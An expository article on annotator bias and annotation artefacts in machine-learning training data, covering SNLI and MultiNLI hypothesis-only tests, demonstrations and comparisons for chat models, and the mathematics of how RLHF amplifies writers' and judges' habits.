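# Annotator bias in written training data: when models learn the writer's style instead of the task

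## Two ways people supply training data: writing and judging

Annotators are people paid or recruited to produce or label training data for machine learning models. In language work, they mainly either write text for a model to learn from or judge existing text, for example by choosing the better of two answers. When annotators write, they choose a length, tone and phrasing, and a model trained on enough of their writing can learn these habits along with the task, or instead of it. Researchers often call this problem "annotator bias". They first studied it closely in datasets that test whether models understand sentences, and it came up again when developers began to train chat assistants on answers written by people.

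### Demonstrations and comparisons

A language model gets most of its ability from predicting the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it continues text fluently but often fails to do what a user wants, so developers train it further on examples of good answers. Each example pairs an input, usually a request called a *prompt*, with a *target*, the output the model should learn to produce for that input. A target that a person writes in full is a *demonstration*. This further training, called *supervised fine-tuning*, makes the model more likely to reproduce the targets word by word.

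*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected demonstrations for its InstructGPT models. A team of about 40 contractors received requests such as "Write a story about a wise frog". They tried to work out what the person making each request wanted, then wrote the answer the model should give, skipping requests that were too unclear.

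*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, includes a demonstration in which an annotator wrote both the prompt and the response. The prompt asks for a poem to help the user remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with a line for each. The annotator wrote rhyming couplets in which helium fills balloons, lithium holds a battery's charge and neon lights up signs. The rhyme, the everyday uses and the exclamation mark after the line on helium were the annotator's choices, not requirements of the prompt. In supervised fine-tuning every word of the poem is a target, so training pushes the model towards rhyming couplets as well as towards the right order of the elements. Meta collected 27,540 annotations of this kind.

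The same request can also yield a judgement. The annotator again writes the prompt, but now two variants of the model each produce a poem. Suppose one poem rhymes well but puts fluorine before oxygen, while the other gets the order right in flat, unrhymed lines. The annotator picks one according to written criteria and marks it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The annotator submits only that choice and its grade. A *comparison* is a judgement that one of two or more outputs is better. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking gave one comparison for every pair of answers, 6 to 36 in total.

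A comparison cannot serve as a training target the way a demonstration can. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. Developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, to score outputs as the judges would. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, and training raises the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons for it, or about fifty for every demonstration.

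People also judge responses outside annotation companies. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses to the same question and asks which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) discusses this as a cheap source of comparisons. Users know better than any contractor what they meant by their question, but they don't have to read both answers before choosing one.

Since these projects, answers generated by a stronger model have "largely won" over human writing in supervised fine-tuning, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because few people can write better ones at the scale required. The picture is mixed for comparisons, and Lambert notes that synthetic judgements perform comparably to human ones in academic work. People still write many of the prompts and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do. Style remains a concern with generated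 answers, because they have a style too.

### How SNLI and MultiNLI came about

Much of the early evidence on writers' habits comes from a different task, *natural language inference*. A model reads a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field," and a second sentence called the hypothesis. It then decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open, which is usually labeled "neutral".

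| Label | What the worker has to write | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A caption that is definitely true of the photo | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | A caption that might be true of the photo | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | A caption that is definitely false of the photo | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

The example comes from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Earlier collections with careful human labels held a few thousand pairs at most, too few to train a neural network well. The Stanford group collected 570,152 pairs by asking people to write sentences. About 2,500 workers took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each photo caption,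 shown without the photo, a worker wrote three new sentences, one for each label. This method gives every sentence a label from the start and produces the three labels in equal numbers, but it also tempts workers to save effort. The guidance warned them not to reuse the same sentence for many captions, which a few had done.

Photo captions describe simple visible scenes and leave out much of what people use language for. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept the method but took premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. For each premise in their corpus, MultiNLI, workers wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The instructions came in five versions, with examples specific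 to each genre. In all, 387 people contributed to 433,000 sentence pairs.

Both projects also used judging to check the written data. For about a tenth of SNLI, four more workers read each finished pair and chose a label. In 91% of these pairs, the majority label matched the one the sentence was written for. This kind of check can catch wrong labels but not patterns in the wording, because a sentence can be a perfectly good contradiction and still be typical of what people write when asked for one.

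Such a pattern is an *annotation artefact*, a trace of how people collected the data that predicts the label without anyone doing the task. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, stress that artefacts do not make any single example incorrect. The problem is that the dataset as a whole has too many examples of a few kinds. The standard test for artefacts is a *hypothesis-only classifier*, a model that predicts the inference label from the hypothesis without the premise. If the three labels are equally common and the wording contains no clues, the model should be right about a third of the time.

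### Where the patterns come from

A hypothesis-only classifier might do well because the word "not" tends to go with contradiction. We can't tell from its success how the word got there. It could have happened in at least three ways.

An artefact may come from one person's habit, such as putting "not" into nearly every false sentence. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, use "annotator bias" in this narrow sense, for artefacts that come from the language of particular annotators. They worry that projects tend to recruit a small group of good workers and have them write in bulk. MultiNLI's contributors produced more than a thousand pairs each on average, and some workers write far more than others, so one prolific writer's habit can appear in a noticeable share of a dataset.

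The cause could also be the task. Almost anyone who needs a false caption quickly will think of negating the true one. A *framing effect* is a change in how people write that comes from the task, whoever the writer is. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) examined a clear example, a set of short stories with endings written by workers. The workers read the first four sentences of a story and wrote two endings, a sensible one and one that did not fit. In one story, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him more. In the sensible ending, the girl is charmed and willing to give him a second chance. The other ending reads "John was happy about being rejected." The same person wrote both endings, so a consistent difference in style between the sensible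 endings and the wrong ones must come from what the workers were trying to do rather than from differences between people.

Workers may also copy the wording and examples in their instructions. This is a framing effect too, but it deserves separate treatment because a project can change its examples without changing its task. Every SNLI worker's instructions included the sentences about the two dogs. Gururangan and colleagues write that this example "likely primed the annotators" to turn dogs into animals and to replace a description of the scenery with "outdoors". Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, call the effect "instruction bias" and observe that earlier work had often attributed such patterns to the annotators' own writing style and background knowledge.

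The label "annotator bias" is loosely used for all three sources, even though they call for different remedies. Hiring more writers dilutes personal habits, but 2,500 people who read the same example about dogs can all copy it. Better examples would not remove the need for someone to invent a false sentence. The sources can also reinforce each other, as when a worker picks up a formula from the instructions and repeats it a thousand times.

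The same confusion can arise with demonstrations for chat models. The couplets in the periodic-table poem may reflect one annotator's taste. But Meta instructed annotators answering risky prompts to address any immediate safety concern first, then explain the risks, then add further information where possible. If a model's cautious answers all follow that order, the pattern probably doesn't come from the annotators' personal styles.

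### Written inputs and written targets

Inference workers and chat annotators both write, but a model takes the inference workers' text as input and learns to produce text like the chat annotators'. In SNLI, workers were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. During training, that sentence is part of the input and the label is the target, so the model never has to write like the worker. The worker's style does damage only where it gives away the label, because the model can then ignore the premise and still score well. If workers wrote equally short sentences for all three labels, sentence length would not help the model predict the label.

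A chat annotator writes the response that the model is trained to reproduce, so the training directly rewards copying the annotator's habits, whether or not they correlate with a label. If every annotator wrote very short answers, the model would learn to do the same. Evidence from inference datasets can therefore show that models exploit writers' patterns when those patterns help predict a label. It is weaker evidence of how far a chat model adopts the style of its demonstrations, and weaker still of whether it does so at the expense of the task.

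*Llama 2* makes the plainest case for moving from writing to judging. It argues that even proficient annotators write very differently from one another, and that a model fine-tuned on their answers learns this variation, including the worst of the writing, and cannot do better than the most skilled writers. People who compare two outputs are "arguably less subject to discrepancy", and they can recognise a good answer that they could not have written, much as people who cannot paint can still judge a painting. Lambert similarly says that comparisons succeed because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

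The claim that written data teaches a model the writer's style is separate from the claim that judging avoids this, and one could be true without the other. Judges don't write the training text, so a model can't learn their phrasing directly, but it can learn their taste. Lambert lists a preference for long answers, formatting habits and flattery of the user among the known biases of comparison data. Agreement between judges doesn't protect against these biases. If forty judges all prefer the longer poem, a reward model trained on their choices will score length.

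## Theory: how a writer's habits enter a model

The mathematics of training explains fairly precisely how a writer's habits enter a model. The explanation differs for written targets, written inputs and comparisons because training fits the model to something different in each case.

### Written targets

Let x stand for a prompt, y for an answer and a for an annotator. When several annotators write demonstrations, the probability that the dataset answers x with y is

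p(y | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · p(y | x, a)

Here p(a | x) is the share of prompts like x that annotator a answers, and p(y | x, a) is the probability that this annotator would write y. The data are a *mixture* of the annotators' distributions, each weighted by the share of prompts that annotator answers.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's own probabilities, q(y | x), to lower the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −log q(y | x) over the demonstrations. For a very large dataset the loss on a prompt comes to

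−Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where the sum runs over all answers y. The entropy H(p) measures how varied the writers' answers are, and no change to the model affects it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers', and it is zero only when the two match. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the mixture, habits included.

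Suppose three annotators write 60%, 25% and 15% of the demonstrations, and they open with a bullet list 90%, 20% and 10% of the time. The share of answers that open with a list is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.605

so the ideal learner opens with a list 60.5% of the time. None of the three writes like that, and the first annotator alone accounts for 54 of the 60.5 points. Nothing in the loss separates a list that the question called for from one that the annotator simply likes. A model that used lists only where they helped would fit these data worse.

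The learner also reproduces each writer's habits together, because each word it produces depends on the ones before it. The first annotator wrote 89% of the answers that open with a list, so after such an opening the ideal learner usually continues as that person would, with the same typical length and sign-off. The first annotator wrote only 15% of the answers with other openings. Each annotator's share can also depend on the prompt. If the first annotator happened to answer every recipe request, the ideal learner would open 90% of its recipes with a list, which the overall figure of 60.5% would not show.

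In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this result for experts who contribute equally. They add that a model which reproduces an average of experts cannot outperform the best of them, much as *Llama 2* argued about fine-tuned chat models. But they also describe how a model can outperform the best expert when its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its choices are, is low. A low temperature favours the choices to which the model already assigns the highest probability, which works like a majority vote among the experts. To test this, they trained models on online chess games, leaving out all players above a certain rating. Models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which they connect to a lack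 of diversity in its data.

The vote removes blunders that different players make in different positions, but *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that this works only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated. A habit that most of the data share wins the vote. In the bullet-list example, if we treat the opening as a single choice between a list and no list, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of lists from 60.5% to 70%. If the model always takes the more probable opening, every answer starts with a list. A low temperature therefore suppresses the minor contributors' quirks and makes the main contributor's habit more common.

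### Written inputs

In inference data the worker's sentence is an input, and a habit matters only through its link with the label. Suppose the three labels are equally common, and a certain word appears in 5% of contradictions but in only 0.2% of entailments and 0.2% of neutral sentences. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sentence with the word is a contradiction is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.002 + 0.002) ≈ 0.93

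A single worker could produce this cue by writing a tenth of the data and using the word in half of their contradictions and 2% of their other sentences, even if nobody else used it. Thousands of workers who each used it in 5% of their contradictions would produce the same figures in the model's training data.

The cue nearly determines the label where it appears, but it appears in only 1.8% of sentences. A classifier using only this cue would be right 34.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% without it. A hypothesis-only classifier that does much better must combine many such cues or use a few that are far more common.

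An ideal learner copies a writer's habits when they appear in its targets, but it doesn't need them when they appear in its inputs. If the premise and hypothesis together determine the label, a model that reads both and reasons correctly already has the lowest possible loss, so a cue from the writer's habits adds nothing. Real models fall short of this ideal, though, and a single word is much easier to learn than an inference between two sentences.

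Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that learning algorithms tend to favour simple rules, including rules whose output rarely changes when one feature of the input changes. To rule out such rules, a dataset would need many pairs of nearly identical sentences with different labels, which are very rare in an ordinary sample of language.

### Competency problems and biased sampling

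Gardner and colleagues define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature of the input, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label. They argue that language understanding should be treated as a competency problem, which makes every correlation between a single word and a label spurious. For example, the word "amazing" usually goes with a positive film review, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and would not decide on that word alone.

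They then model annotators as biased samplers. An annotator draws an example from an ideal, unbiased pool. If the example combines a certain feature with the "wrong" label, the annotator rejects it with probability r and draws again. Imagine that the pool holds 100 positive and 100 negative reviews containing "amazing". An annotator who rejects half of the negative ones keeps 100 positive and 50 negative, so two thirds of the reviews with "amazing" are now positive. In general, with two labels, the probability of the favoured label given the feature becomes

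1 / (2 − r)

The probability is one half when r is zero and rises to one as r approaches one. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the results look similar to what people write, not that people write this way. In the formula, the bias doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data from the same process gives a more precise estimate of the same skewed probability.

This leads to a statistical test. For a word that occurs n times, let p̂ be the share of occurrences that go with a given label, and p₀ the share expected without bias, one third in SNLI. The test computes

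z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

and flags the word if z is too large for chance. The group tested about 28,000 words at once, so they set a strict threshold (a Bonferroni correction at the 1% level), which works out at a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times must go with one label about 57% of the time to cross it. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough.

Earlier analyses, including that of Gururangan and colleagues, ranked words by how strongly they were associated with a label. The test also takes into account how often a word occurs, and it found many ordinary words with slight but reliable skews toward one label. "For" and "to" had the highest z values for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

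Models trained on the data react to these words. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a language model fine-tuned on SNLI. The model assigned a label a higher probability when the input was one of the 50 words with the highest z for that label than when it was one of the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect in full sentences could differ.

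In the sampling model too, hiring more annotators dilutes only the habits they do not have in common, and the same is true for written targets. If three annotators each open 60% of their answers with a list, 60% of the combined answers open with a list, regardless of what share each annotator wrote.

Other researchers have objected to calling all single-word correlations spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that words correlate with labels under almost any conditions. For example, reviewers may like pizza more than sushi. Even without such preferences, some words will predict the label unless negated and plain phrases are perfectly balanced. A significant z therefore doesn't prove that annotators were biased, and Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features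 in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly separates words that are irrelevant to the label from words the label at least partly depends on. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" should not affect a review's sentiment, whereas removing "not" often reverses it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question whether balancing individual words would help. In their smallest training set, "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, but a model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words leaves cues in longer phrases, and balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. These replies seem right to me in theory, but the test can still produce a list of suspicious words. Connecting those words to the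 people who wrote them requires other evidence.

### Comparisons and the pairwise loss

A reward model learns only from the judge's choice, usually on the assumption that the probability of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the loss for one comparison is then

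−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the judge chose and y_l the one the judge rejected.

Suppose an answer's score is its quality, s, plus a fixed bonus h if it opens with a bullet list. If both candidates open with a list, the difference is

(s_w + h) − (s_l + h) = s_w − s_l

If both answers get the same bonus h for using a list, the bonus cancels and the loss doesn't depend on h, so the comparison doesn't train the reward model to favor or penalize lists. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, every demonstration that opens with a list makes lists more probable. Rafailov and colleagues prove a general form of the cancellation: adding any amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. If judges like lists of steps but dislike lists that chop up an argument, the two answers can get different bonuses, which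 don't fully cancel.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that only a *mixed pair*, in which one answer has the habit and the other does not, can create a gap in reward between answers with the habit and answers without it. If the model that produces the candidates opens with a list 60.5% of the time, and draws the two answers in each pair independently, about 48% of pairs are mixed. If it does so 99% of the time, only 2% are mixed, so judges have few chances to express a view on the habit, however much they dislike it.

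### How a slight preference grows

When developers optimise the chat model against the reward model's scores, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For a given prompt, the aim is to find probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the calculation includes a constant λ that is the same for every answer. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

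r(y) − β(log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

The best model multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by an exponential function of that answer's reward. If answers with a habit score Δ higher than otherwise equal answers, optimisation multiplies the odds of the habit by exp(Δ / β).

A slight preference among judges can more than double how often a model shows a habit. In one experiment on judges' tastes, the preference was 52.4%, which corresponds under the Bradley–Terry model to a reward gap of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the habit's odds by exp(0.096 / 0.1), or about 2.6. A habit found in 10% of the starting model's answers has odds of 1 to 9. These become 2.6 to 9, so the habit appears in about 22.5% of answers after training.

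| Penalty weight β | Odds multiplied by | A 10% habit becomes | A 60.5% habit becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 10.9% | 62.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 22.5% | 80.0% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 43.1% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 93.1% | 99.5% |

The last column starts from the bullet-list habit that the model learned from the three annotators' demonstrations. With no penalty, even a slight preference is enough to make the model always choose the preferred answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that split judges 51% to 49%, where the model that earns the most reward always gives the majority's answer. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because maximising even an accurate reward has this effect.

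If judges are exactly indifferent, the gap is zero and the lists stay at 60.5%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the starting model, and that weakening the penalty doesn't change this. Judging therefore doesn't by itself remove a habit that came from the writers, but it can if judges mildly dislike the habit. At a penalty weight of 0.1, if judges chose the answer with the list about 43.5% of the time, lists would fall from 60.5% to 10%.

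Judges may also prefer whatever sounds familiar, which would strengthen many inherited habits at once. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) models this preference by adding α log π₀(y) to the reward, so that answers the starting model finds more probable score higher. In the solution, this raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α is positive, probability then shifts from rare answers to common ones among those that are equally good. To check the sign, the paper uses 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and estimates α at 0.57. This is good evidence that the preference exists, but the number can't go directly into the formula because it was fitted to the average probability per word fragment rather than the probability of the whole answer.

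### Assumptions, and what is left to experiment

The amplification example assumes that answers with and without the habit are otherwise equally good, but in practice a habit may correlate with quality. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a starting model that sounds confident mostly when it is correct. The reward model then learns that confidence is good, even if the judges don't care about confidence, and training reinforces it.

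Rewards also vary within each group of answers. The exact formula of Shapira and colleagues compares the average of exp(r / β) between answers that have a trait and answers that lack it. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with very high scores dominate these averages, so a trait can spread even if it lowers the typical score. They tested the simpler prediction, based on average scores, for agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When they drew several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so the prediction gave the right direction for this trait and this way of optimising.

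The formula is less reliable at predicting how large a habit will be. It assumes that the reward model's gap equals the judges' gap, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that standard training can magnify subtle patterns in comparison data. The penalty weight β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Training also may not reach the best solution. It can stop early, which leaves a habit smaller than the formula predicts. It can also overshoot. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent the exact solution, a weak penalty tends to push it towards a handful of outputs.

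For written targets, the mixture formula mainly assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them exactly. A chat model sees perhaps tens of thousands of demonstrations, and it starts with habits from its earlier training. The formula gives the point towards which fine-tuning pulls the model, but not how far the model gets or whether it picks up style sooner than substance. It also doesn't show that a model learns the writer's habits instead of the task, since a perfect fit would include both. Whether one displaces the other depends on how real models learn from limited data. To find out, researchers have to change the style of the answers while keeping their content the same.

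## Tests that hide part of the input

The hypothesis-only classifier is an example of a test in which researchers remove information the task requires and train a model on the rest. They compare the model's accuracy with the *majority baseline*, the accuracy of giving every example the most common label. If a hypothesis-only classifier does much better than this baseline, the wording of the hypotheses must carry information about the label.

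### What a classifier finds in the hypothesis alone

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly from the hypotheses alone, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the test set from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the test set from different genres, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%. The cues therefore depend little on the genre of the premise.

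To find the words responsible, they ranked words by *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The score is zero for an unrelated word and rises as the word becomes typical of the label. Rare words would top the ranking by chance, because a word that occurs once always has a single label. The group therefore added 100 to the raw counts. Suppose a word occurs five times, always in contradictions. Its counts under the three labels change from 5, 0 and 0 to 105, 100 and 100, so contradictions make up 34% of the total and the score is close to zero. A frequent cue keeps a high score. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 uses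 of "nobody is" in SNLI's training data, all of them in contradictions. With 100 added to each count, contradictions would still make up 90% of the phrase's total.

The top words for entailment in SNLI included "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Workers seem to have replaced the dog, guitar or beach in a caption with something more general, which is a safe way to write a true sentence. For neutral sentences, they added a plausible detail, often a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was doing it to help provide for her family.

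The words associated with contradiction included "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat". Saying that someone is asleep contradicts almost any caption about an activity, and "cat" is probably on the list because many of the photos show dogs. Each of the top five words occurred in only 0.1% to 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many weak cues.

Hypothesis length was another cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, while 60% of entailments had seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Some workers apparently wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailments used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

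### Easy and hard examples

To see what these results about the data mean for models that read both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. They called an example "easy" if fastText had labelled its hypothesis correctly and "hard" if not. They then trained three of the best inference models of the time on the full training sets, premises included, and tested them on each part.

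| Model | SNLI: all | Easy | Hard | MultiNLI (same genres): all | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

DIIN, the best of the three, fell from 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set to 72.7% on the hard part. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts and that the field had overestimated their ability. The first conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. The wording of hard examples suggests the wrong label or no clear label, and they may be more difficult for any reader or more often mislabelled. Without human scores on both parts, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from lost cues. DIIN's 72.7% is also far above chance, so it must have been using the premise much of the time.

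### Written and judged datasets compared

People wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, eight of which were built differently. In five of the eight, people judged sentence pairs that software had assembled. In the other three, software converted data from another language task into inference examples. The classifier this time was a neural network that received only the hypothesis.

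| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Examples | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by workers | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI | Written by workers | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 | 20.1 |
| SciTail | Judged: science exam answers turned into statements | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 6.5 |
| JOCI | Judged: sentences generated by software | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 | 5.4 |
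| SICK | Judged: existing sentences altered by rules | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| MPE | Judged: simplified photo captions | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
| ADD-1 | Judged: an adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| SPR | Converted: templates about people and things in an event | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 | 21.1 |
| FN+ | Converted: one word replaced by a supposed paraphrase | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 3.6 |
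| DPR | Converted: a pronoun replaced by a noun | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction, although the written datasets gained 35 and 20 points and the judged ones between 0 and 6.5. SPR gained more than MultiNLI, even though nobody wrote its hypotheses for the purpose. The judged datasets' smaller gains may also reflect their higher majority baselines, which leave less room for improvement.

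Dataset size may matter too, since the four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest. On each of them the classifier gave every example the majority label, perhaps because it had too little data to learn from. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) supports this explanation for SICK. Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and tested it on SICK and JOCI. They measured the probability that it would rank a sentence with a given label above a sentence without it, where 0.5 means guessing. It scored 0.63 on SICK, so SICK's hypotheses contain some of the same cues as SNLI's, even though Poliak and colleagues' classifier had done no better than the majority label there. It scored 0.51 on JOCI, where a classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

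The gains in the converted datasets have different causes. In FN+, software swapped a word for a candidate paraphrase, and a bad swap often produced a sentence such as "That is the way the system creations", which is ungrammatical as well as not entailed. Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 by hand and found that 88% of the hypotheses the classifier correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. In SPR, a typical hypothesis states that somebody or something was sentient. The classifier correctly accepted this for "experts" and rejected it for "the campaign", which takes only general knowledge about people and campaigns. A careful reader would use that knowledge too, so a high score without the premise doesn't always mean that the data are faulty.

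### Removing the cues

Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the easy examples a simple classifier identifies can create new artefacts in the training data. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain the word "no", of which 840 are contradictions and the rest divide equally between the other labels. Deleting the 840 leaves 160 sentences with "no", none of them contradictions, so the word now rules out the label it used to predict. Deletion also removes examples of real relations, such as a dog being an animal, which a model needs in order to learn them.

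In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) deleted training examples more selectively. They searched the hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that occurred in at least 50 training examples and appeared with one label more often than a chosen threshold. For example, 95.9% of the hypotheses that contained "A", then any two words, then "outdoors" at the end of the sentence were labeled entailment. They deleted every training example that contained such a pattern and compared this with deleting the same number at random. Their test sets were stricter than the earlier ones. Every pattern in an easy hypothesis pointed to the right label, and every pattern in a hard one pointed to a wrong label.

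With a threshold of 70%, 44% of SNLI's training data remained. The InferSent model then scored 61.5% on the hard examples, compared with 56.0% after random deletion, and 86.4% on the easy ones, compared with 96.9%. Liu and colleagues responded to the worry about new artefacts by pointing out that they mostly deleted phrases such as "There are no" rather than every "no". That makes new artefacts less likely, but they did not test for them.

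Their second method kept all the data and changed the training. An extra classifier predicted the label from InferSent's internal representation of the hypothesis, and training adjusted that representation to make the classifier fail. The most effective version also gave some examples more weight, depending on whether they contained the patterns.

| InferSent trained on SNLI | All | Easy | Hard | Gap |
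|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 | 38.3 |
| Training against the cues | 80.9 | 78.2 | 67.3 | 10.9 |

The gap shrank by 27.4 points, but 19 of those came from lower accuracy on easy examples and only 8.4 from higher accuracy on hard ones. Some loss on easy examples is expected when a model stops relying on cues, but the change in the gap alone overstates the improvement. On MultiNLI, the method cut the gap from 38.3 to 20.6 points and raised accuracy on hard examples by 4.4 points.

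Zhang and colleagues weighted the examples instead of deleting any, so that those whose label was easy to guess from the hypothesis counted for less. To check for leftover cues, they trained a hypothesis-only classifier on the weighted SNLI data. Its score on their ranking measure fell from 0.85 to 0.53, close to guessing. When they left out a term that limits extreme weights, the score fell to 0.48, which means that the cues had begun to slightly favor the wrong label, much as Gururangan and colleagues had feared. With the weights that gave 0.53, DIIN scored eight points lower on SNLI's own test set and less than one point higher on SICK and on JOCI.

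Román Jaimes left the hypothesis alone and had a language model make a small change to the premise that reversed the label. For example, "The boys are outside" appears once with a premise that makes it true and once with a premise that puts the boys on an indoor trampoline. Any phrase that might give away the label now occurs under two labels, so it no longer predicts either. After training on such pairs, a small model got both members of a pair right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the same procedure produced both the training and test pairs, so some of the improvement may come from learning how the language model edits.

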